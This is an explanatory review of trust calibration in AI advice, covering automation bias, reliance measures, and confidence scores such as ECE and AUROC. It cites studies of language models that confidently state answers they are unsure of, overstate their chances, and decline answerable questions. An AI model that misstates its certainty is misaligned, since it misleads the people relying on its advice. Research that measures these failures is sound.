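# Calibrated trust in AI advice: model confidence and whether human reliance tracks reliability

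## Reliability, confidence, trust and reliance as four separate things

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches how well the system performs. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed the idea for operators of aircraft, ships and factories. Others have since applied it to AI systems that advise on diagnoses, investments and police work. The usual aim is appropriate reliance, which means that the operator (the person who receives the advice and is responsible for the decision) should follow the advice only when the available evidence suggests it is the better choice.

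In everyday talk about "trusting AI," people conflate four things that can vary separately: how often the system is right, how sure it appears, what the operator thinks of it, and what the operator does with its advice.

### One caseworker, four notions

A hypothetical caseworker in a city housing office decides emergency grants for people about to lose their homes. An AI assistant reads the applicant's file, retrieves the rules and recommends whether to grant or refuse. It displays a figure, such as 90%, beside the recommendation. She can accept the recommendation, overrule it or pass the case to a supervisor. Similar tools are already in use. Nava, an American public benefit corporation, ran a 14-week pilot of a chatbot with 61 benefits caseworkers from six organisations in Los Angeles County.

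Reliability is a property of the assistant. It is the share of the assistant's recommendations that are right within a stated class of cases. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of routine claims, where the applicant has a written lease and a single employer, and on 60% of unusual ones, such as a claim from a lodger with no lease whose host has asked her to leave. If four claims in five are routine, its overall reliability is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. That figure is correct for the caseload as a whole, but too low for the tenant with a lease and far too high for the lodger. It also changes with the mix of claims. If half the claims after a flood are unusual, the same assistant is right 77.5% of the time.

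Reliability can differ even with the form of the question. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested Nava's chatbot on multiple-choice and free-text versions of 89 questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It got 85% right in the multiple-choice version and 76% in the free-text version.

Model confidence is a number or phrase that the system attaches to an answer to indicate how likely that answer is to be right, such as the 90% on the caseworker's screen. The figure may not be informative, so somebody has to check against decided cases whether answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten (calibration) and whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones (discrimination).

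Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. The caseworker's trust is her view of how far she can depend on the assistant, regardless of what the screen displays or how reliable the assistant has actually been.

Reliance is an act. She relies on the assistant when she follows its recommendation. An observer can see this clearly only when the recommendation differs from what she would have decided herself. If she had already decided to refuse and the assistant recommends refusal, the refusal in the file is not evidence that she relied on the assistant.

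Reliability, confidence, trust and reliance are different kinds of thing, so they require different evidence. An auditor can measure the assistant's reliability by checking its recommendations against correct decisions, and can read its confidence from a log. The auditor has to ask the caseworker how much she trusts the assistant, and watch what she does to see how much she relies on it.

### How they come apart

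On a Friday afternoon, the caseworker has forty files left. She has little trust in the assistant, which got two lodger cases wrong in the spring, but she relies on it for all forty because she has no time to do anything else. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, note that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. People may also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't, because they lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

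Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found both patterns in the same people. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared human and AI explanations of problems in electrical engineering. The students considered teaching assistants more credible but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI, though they considered it error-prone, because it was private and always available. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and "reliance" here means choosing whom to ask, which is looser than giving up one's own answer. Still, privacy and availability are unrelated to accuracy, so improving accuracy alone might not change this kind of reliance.

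Trust can also fail to follow reliability. Gosciak and colleagues gave 45 questions about SNAP to each of 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who do nearly the same job as the invented caseworker. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers had set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%. The caseworkers' beliefs about their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following roughly 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between more and less accurate chatbots.

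The study's design may explain some of that flatness. More than half of the 94 participants saw a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, which left less variation for their estimates to track, and only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. But 26 participants saw a chatbot that got 12 to 21 of the 45 questions wrong. If people were noticing a difference that large, it would probably show up at least weakly in the correlation.

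Confidence can differ from reliability without any operator involved. If the assistant displays 95% confidence on the lodger's file but is right in only 60% of such cases, the displayed figure is wrong before the caseworker sees it. Her low opinion of the tool may even keep her from relying on it.

### From misuse and disuse to calibrated trust

Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary in 1997, when they described three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the system or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a system that could have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

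They attribute much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rare the event being detected is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and a warning light comes on for every fault but also on 1% of flights without one. Over a thousand flights, the crew will see about ten false warnings for each true one. A crew that starts to ignore the light is right that most of its warnings are false, but will still miss the real fault.

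Lee and See explain reliance mainly through trust. In their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on a faulty navigation system, which took them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills relied too little on automation, rejecting controllers that could have helped them. To connect these actions with states of mind, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude (trust), which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour (reliance) as far as circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and the operator's self-confidence can all affect whether trust leads to reliance, so Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

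They call trust calibrated when its level matches the system's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse. (Calibration here describes a person's attitude, whereas the calibration of a confidence score describes the system's numbers.) They also define resolution as how much trust changes when capability changes, so an operator who trusts a poor system almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and situations or to the system as a whole. In the housing office, a caseworker who expects the assistant to be right 88% of the time on every file has matched her trust to its average accuracy, but because her trust lacks specificity, she will rely on it too much for lodgers and too little for tenants with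 a lease.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes in full an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting errors into omission and commission errors. The caseworker commits an omission error if she overlooks an out-of-date income statement because the assistant did not flag it. She commits a commission error if she refuses a grant on the assistant's recommendation even though a letter in the file proves the applicant eligible.

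How often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement depends heavily on the denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared medical experts' first estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue with their estimates after AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that frequency but made the errors larger. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right and this error was impossible, so the rate must be higher among assessments where it was possible.

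*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a narrower set of trials, only those in which the AI gave wrong advice on an easy identification task. The restriction makes sense because on a hard task it can be reasonable to follow a system that turns out to be mistaken. In these trials, the odds of following the wrong advice were about 60% lower for participants from the US Military Academy at West Point than for members of the general public.

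Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real applicants had later performed. Before the main task, some watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, while others saw their own results, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new applicants. The bonus paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

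Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. However, participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds, so their choice reflects their overall judgment of the model. The studies don't show whether participants could have told its good forecasts from its bad ones, which the caseworker has to do with each new file.

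The same workforce can rely on a tool too much on some questions and too little on others. When Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion on an easy question, their accuracy was about two thirds lower than that of colleagues who saw none, although the comparison included only four easy questions. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right reached 65% accuracy, compared with 22% in the control group and the 100% they would have scored by copying the chatbot. Telling such a workforce to trust the tool more would help on the hard questions and do harm on the easy ones.

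### The judge-advisor experiment

To observe reliance directly, a researcher needs to know what the operator would have done without the advice. In the standard arrangement, the judge-advisor system, the participant gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a sequential procedure.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation mentioned to show they had read it. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

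In the housing office example, the caseworker would record "grant" or "refuse" before seeing the assistant's recommendation. If the two agree, the case shows little about reliance. If they differ, one of them is right, and she can switch to the right answer, switch to the wrong one, keep the right answer or keep the wrong one. Formal measures of reliance are calculated from counts of these four outcomes. They have to separate good switches from bad ones because the overall rate of switching doesn't show whether relying on the AI helped. In the pathology experiment, experts switched to the AI's side of the diagnostic threshold 67 times, and 29 of those changes corrected a mistake while 38 introduced a new one.

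The design may understate over-reliance in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start, because a participant who must commit to an answer first has already done the thinking that a hurried caseworker might skip. Gosciak and colleagues avoided this by showing the question and suggestion together and comparing the results with a separate control group, but they could not then tell what any one caseworker would have answered alone. Another weakness is that 20 of the 22 studies in the review used novices.

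### Two ideas, one measurement

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. Researchers typically vary how trustworthy the AI is, record how often people follow it, and treat that one measure as evidence about both. If so, much of what researchers claim to know about calibrated trust is about behaviour. By this measure, the caseworker on her Friday afternoon would count as trusting the AI.

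Questionnaires alone do not solve this problem. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much research measures trust with a single overall self-report, whereas calibration is about how trust relates to what the system can do in the conditions people encounter. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of AI, describes a three-item trust scale that responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts people's intention to rely on it. But a high or low score on such a scale cannot show that someone has good judgement. To draw conclusions about reliability, confidence, trust and reliance, a study has to measure all four in the same cases.

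Benk and Sokol also object, more fundamentally, that trust can be called calibrated only if there is a standard of correctness for the advice, and many decisions lack one. Their example is a hiker who follows a correct recommendation of the shorter path and is hurt in a storm because the path offers no shelter. They accept that the framework suits well-defined problems with known options and outcomes. Part of the caseworker's decision fits that description, since a second expert can usually verify whether an applicant meets the conditions for a grant. But an assistant's 95% reliability on eligibility gives no information about whether the grant is the best help for that family.

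## What a model's confidence score measures

Developers could produce the 90% that the caseworker sees beside a recommendation in several ways. Her assistant runs on a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process does not in itself yield a probability that the recommendation is correct, so developers have to construct a confidence score from something else, and its meaning depends on what they use.

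### Where the score comes from

Before each token, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the recommendation is a single word, such as "refuse", developers can use that word's probability as the confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation, but strictly the score is the chance that the model writes that word. In a longer answer, the model may spread its probability over many phrasings of the same conclusion, so a low score may reflect only the choice of wording. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often withhold these probabilities from customers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the probabilities work well for classification, but training on human ratings distorts them.

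Developers can also measure confidence by running the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. The answers can differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. If the assistant reads the lodger's file ten times and recommends refusal six times and a grant four times, its confidence in refusal is 0.6. Refusals worded differently still count as agreement, so phrasing doesn't affect the score. However, ten runs take ten times as much computation as one.

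Another approach is to show the model its finished answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score. Some developers use a separate model to judge the answer, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from the original model's internal activity.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models to answer a four-option question and give a number from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a pure guess. Hedges such as "probably" convey the same kind of information less precisely. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the position of a stated confidence determines what information it can draw on, so a figure given before the reasoning cannot reflect anything the model works out later.

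A model generates its stated percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and this figure can disagree with the model's token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models often contain usable information about their accuracy that the stated figure doesn't reflect, and that training on instructions and human feedback pushes stated figures further towards certainty. *I-CALM* (2026) adds that the quality of stated confidence depends on the prompt. A supplier could therefore change the number on the caseworker's screen by rewording a prompt, without making the model's recommendations more accurate.

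### Calibration error and AUROC

Developers have to test a confidence score, whatever its source, on answers that someone has already checked. Two measures are standard, one for calibration and one for discrimination.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the mean confidence in each band with the share of its answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of all the answers:

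ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n(b) is the number in band b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. An error of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every band.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

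AUROC = (W + T/2) / (R × F)

R and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers, so R × F is the number of ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. W is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, and T is the number of pairs in which the scores are tied. A value of 0.5 means that the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

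Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and its developers try three ways of scoring them.

| Scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on 500 answers (450 right), 0.3 on the other 500 (150 right) | 0 | 0.81 |
| The same two groups, relabelled 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.81 |

If a model gives every answer a confidence score of 0.6 and 60% of its answers are right, the score is perfectly calibrated. But it doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check, because every answer has the same score.

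The two-level score is just as well calibrated, with 90% of answers right in one group and 30% in the other, but it also ranks the answers. The 600 right and 400 wrong answers form 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 450 × 350 = 157,500 pairs, and the two scores tie in another 450 × 50 + 150 × 350 = 75,000. Counting each tie as half gives 157,500 + 37,500 = 195,000, or 0.81 of all pairs.

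Relabelling the groups 0.99 and 0.8 doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays the same. But the scores now exceed accuracy by 0.09 in the high group and 0.5 in the low group, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.295. Once somebody has checked enough answers, the developers can easily fix this by changing the labels back. Relabelling can't fix the constant score, because it gives every answer the same value and so can't separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

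A known weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bands. Suppose half of a system's answers have a score of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. In a single band from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the error is 0. Splitting the band at 0.85 raises the error to 0.10.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score for this reason. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and it needs no bands. Lower is better. However, it mixes calibration with discrimination. In the example above, the constant score gets 0.24 and the two-level score 0.15, though both have a calibration error of 0.

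In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the most accurate of 15 models on their 200 questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That finding needs some care, because Gemini's Brier score and that of the winner, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, were both 0.103 to three decimals. The larger differences are more convincing. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

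### What weak discrimination costs

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that good calibration has drawn attention away from poor discrimination. In the studies it reviews, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. One study, which scored answers by how far repeated samples agreed in meaning, found an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

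To show what such values imply, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. They then withheld every answer scoring below a threshold and raised the threshold until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%. This also withheld 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the same reduction still withheld about 28% of the right answers, and that share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

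For every 1,000 questions, a model that could have answered 750 correctly therefore answers 360 correctly and 50 incorrectly. About 12% of its answers are wrong because the 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers.

The loss depends on the shape of the distributions as well as on AUROC. The two-level score in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.81. Withholding the answers in its low group cuts wrong answers from 40% of all questions to 5% and loses only a quarter of the right ones, because few of the wrong answers are in the high group. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers plot the whole trade-off instead of reporting one AUROC figure.

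Developers face this trade-off in real releases. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had no sources to consult. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Researchers disagree about why discrimination is so limited. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to separate their true statements from their false ones. They point out that probes for truthfulness generalise poorly, and that training models to confess works for deliberate violations but not for factual errors. Others argue that models do represent the truth and that researchers need better ways to extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for the many obscure facts a user might ask about, but a probe could fail under either explanation.

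### Faithful uncertainty

If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, six in ten will be right. Declining to answer loses those six, while stating every answer flatly presents the four errors as facts. Yona and colleagues propose that the model answer with a hedge, worded so that the confidence a reader would take from it matches the model's internal confidence. They call this faithful uncertainty.

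They measure internal confidence by agreement. For a claim A and k repeated samples,

conf(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k

The other quantity is decisiveness, dec(A), the probability that a reader would give to the claim going only by its wording. In practice, another language model estimates it. The faithfulness of a response is then

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over its claims

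In the lodger's case, four in ten samples contradict the refusal, so confidence in the refusal is 0.6. If the assistant writes "the applicant is not eligible" and a reader would take that as 95% certain, faithfulness is 1 − (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.65. A reader might take "Probably not eligible, but this is a close call" as 60% certain, which would score 1.

Current models do not match their wording to their confidence well. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of the measure that gives equal weight to each level of confidence. A model whose wording had no relation to its confidence would score 0.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

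Yona and colleagues think this problem is more tractable than eliminating errors, since a model can match its wording to its internal state whether or not its answer is true. For the same reason, a faithful answer can still be wrong. If the assistant has learned a repealed rule on lodgers, it may recommend refusal in all ten samples. Its internal confidence is then 1, so a flat "not eligible" is almost perfectly faithful, even though the recommendation is wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can reduce them. A faithful hedge gives the caseworker access to the model's internal signal but doesn't make that signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

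They also discuss the objection that people prefer decisive answers, and reply that a hedge can apply to one date or one line of code rather than the whole response. Whether readers interpret hedges as intended is a separate question. A more technical worry is that a model might learn to hedge based on surface features of a question, such as the mention of something rare, rather than on its actual uncertainty. A single number also leaves out the reason for the uncertainty. An ambiguous question and a missing fact may both produce a score of 60%, though the caseworker would respond to them differently.

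### Calibration in late 2026

Recent models differ in the direction of their errors as well as the size. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models as agents that answer questions about changes in land from four decades of satellite data, and recorded a stated confidence with each answer. Some questions needed only a calculation from recorded measurements, while others required a map, which was harder. For six of the models, the figures on the questions they answered were:

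| Model | AUROC | Calculation: mean confidence | Calculation: right | Mapping: mean confidence | Mapping: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 71% | 94.2% | 63% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 71% | 95.9% | 62% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 90% | 94.5% | 84% | 88.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 88% | 94.9% | 82% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 94% | 91.8% | 91% | 66.1% |
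| Kimi K2.5 | 0.70 | 89% | 82.5% | 82% | 55.0% |

The two Claude models, from Anthropic, were clearly underconfident. Opus 5.5 gave a confidence below 0.7 in 37% of its runs and was right in 79% of those, so anyone who rechecked them all would find mostly correct work. The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came closer to matching their accuracy, though the comparison favors Astra because it often declined to answer. In one group of 73 questions, Astra declined 25 in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 got 12 of those 25 right every time.

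Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, close to the range that Yona and colleagues found in earlier studies. The tasks differ, so the comparison cannot show whether discrimination has improved. However, the AUROC results are evidence against an older finding, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* repeats, that stated confidence is almost unrelated to accuracy.

Other recent tests found marked overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or above on all 123 answers. Its mean confidence was 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated on the answers it rated 90 or above, with a mean confidence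 of 94.5 and 94.8% right. The grading program sometimes rejected right answers in an unexpected format, such as a different date style, so the true overconfidence was probably smaller.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a far larger gap in research mathematics. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the mean probability was 0.617, but the model settled only nine, a success rate of 0.103. The calibration error was 0.513. The ranking was still of some use for deciding what to attempt. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures with a probability of 0.75 or more included four of the nine successes, although nine successes are too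 few to measure the ranking's quality precisely. Choosing conjectures by their high estimates also exaggerates the overconfidence, because such a list will contain many whose estimates are too high.

A similar selection affects Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, since contributors had to find questions that defeated several leading models. At launch, models got fewer than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. In December 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard gets 54.8% right with an error of 39, and the next gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. (The leaderboard squares the gaps before averaging them, so its errors are not comparable with ECE.)

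### Unfamiliar cases

A score is calibrated only for a particular mix of cases. The housing assistant is right on 88% of all claims, so a score of 88% on every claim would be calibrated, but it would overstate the lodger's chances of a correct recommendation by 28 points. After the flood, half the claims are unusual and overall reliability drops to 77.5%, so the same score would be 10.5 points too high, though the assistant has not changed. A score of 95% on routine claims and 60% on unusual ones would remain calibrated under either mix.

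That protection depends on the score falling far enough on hard cases, and often it does not. In *EarthRecord*, every model's stated confidence was lower on mapping questions than on calculations. But Gemini 3 Flash's mean confidence fell by only about 3 points while its accuracy fell by 26, so it was nearly calibrated on calculations and 25 points overconfident on mapping questions. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tested how well models spot unsupported or inconsistent statements, found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. On one type of error, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95.

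Some confidence scores stay better calibrated than others on tasks that differ from those used to calibrate or train them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated scores on mathematics problems in some languages and tested them in others. Its method, which uses agreement between samples, had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on tasks similar to their training tasks, but not consistently on programming and factual questions.

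When the kind of case changes, the order of the scores tends to hold up better than their level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes how developers can use about 50 checked cases of the new kind to fit a simple adjustment that rescales the scores without reordering them, which reportedly recovers most of the lost calibration. The housing office could do the same with 50 decided lodger cases, but the result would be rough. If the assistant was right on 30 of the 50, its true reliability for lodgers could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

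Rescaling confidence scores cannot help when the inputs go wrong in a way nobody has checked for. *EarthRecord* altered one satellite instrument's readings for some questions, so that a careless analysis would find a change in the land that had not occurred. In 226 runs, models that had answered correctly with the original readings answered incorrectly with the altered ones. Their mean stated confidence fell only from 0.86 to 0.79, and in 100 of those runs confidence did not fall.

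## Calibrated trust as a belief that matches reliability

### Right on average, right case by case

One caseworker expects the housing assistant to be right on 88% of files, whether routine or unusual. A colleague expects it to be right on 95% of routine files and 60% of unusual ones. Both expectations match the assistant's overall accuracy, so the two caseworkers would give the same answer if a questionnaire asked how often the assistant is right.

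The two caseworkers differ when they decide which recommendations to follow. Suppose each, working alone, is right on 85% of routine claims and 75% of unusual ones. The caseworker who expects the assistant to be right 88% of the time on both kinds of claim will follow every recommendation, because 88% is better than her own accuracy on either kind, and she will be right on 88% of files. Her colleague follows the assistant on routine claims and her own judgement on unusual ones, and is right on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%. The whole gain comes from the unusual claims, where applicants get a right decision 75% of the time instead of 60%.

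Calibration error and AUROC, the two measures used for confidence scores, also work for beliefs if the operator gives a probability for each recommendation. Both caseworkers have a calibration error of 0, but the first has an AUROC of 0.5 and her colleague has an AUROC of 0.77.

Knowing where the assistant is weak helps only if the operator has a better alternative. If the colleague were right on just 50% of unusual claims, the assistant would still be more reliable at 60%, and her finer knowledge would not change whether she used its answer or her own. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticises methods that calibrate trust using the AI's confidence alone, because they ignore the person's own chance of being right. According to *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), showing a confidence figure with each prediction can help people calibrate their trust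 case by case, but better decisions may depend on people knowing things that make up for the AI's errors.

### What people infer from an answer

Most people who use a language model don't see its internal confidence, so they have to judge how likely an answer is to be right from its text, which usually includes an explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

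The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to the participants. The calibration gap is their term for the difference in calibration between people and the model, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
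| GPT-3.5 | The model's own | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| GPT-3.5 | People's, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| GPT-3.5 | People's, wording matched to model confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | The model's own | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| PaLM2 | People's, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| PaLM2 | People's, wording matched to model confidence | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | The model's own | 0.141 | 0.781 |
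| GPT-4o | People's, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4o | People's, wording matched to model confidence | 0.111 | 0.689 |

People shown the default explanations told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models' token probabilities separated the two much better, which means they contained useful information that readers couldn't get from the text.

The calibration gap was small for GPT-4o but large for the multiple-choice questions, mainly because people overestimated the models. The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so someone who correctly judged its usual accuracy would have overestimated it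 here. The choice of questions doesn't explain the weak discrimination, though, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates.

A second set of experiments varied how sure the models sounded and how much they wrote. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure", in about nine words. People's estimates were highest after long explanations, lower after short ones, and lowest with no explanation. But the extra text did not help them find the errors. Their mean AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A caseworker who reads a full page of reasons for refusing the lodger may feel surer than she would after a single line, without having better grounds.

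The wording also strongly affected people's estimates, which were highest when the model wrote that it was sure, lower for "somewhat sure" and lowest for "not sure". The researchers had spread these phrases evenly over the questions regardless of the model's confidence, so people were responding to wording that gave no information about accuracy.

To estimate what would happen if the wording did match the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where it already matched. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept responses to "not sure" if the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower. Both gaps were smaller in the responses they kept, as the table shows. However, nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently followed its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same responses. Averaged over all the cut-offs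 they tried, GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, which is a smaller improvement but still clearly better than the default explanations.

This is some evidence that readers take hedges roughly as intended, which the proposal for faithful uncertainty depends on. But matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose an answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. They were better at recognising doubtful answers, but didn't know enough to choose better ones. A caseworker who knows the housing rules might benefit more.

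Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons the explanations sounded too certain. Human raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so training on their preferences may make models more persuasive than they should be. A model that has already written its answer may also continue with whatever text best fits that answer. The figures for these three models are weak evidence about current ones, but readers' habit of judging an answer by its length and tone has probably changed less than the models have.

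### Learning what a confidence figure is worth

A caseworker who uses the same assistant for months might learn that it is right less than 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn this. Two hundred participants completed 50 trials each. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct.

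In fact the colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could not work out the answer themselves. The AI was right half the time, so participants would score 50% whether they always believed it or never did. To do better, a participant had to believe it at some confidence levels and not at others, which makes this a test of case-by-case trust.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. For each version, the table gives the middle of the confidence range for right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged it correctly at the start and end.

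| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
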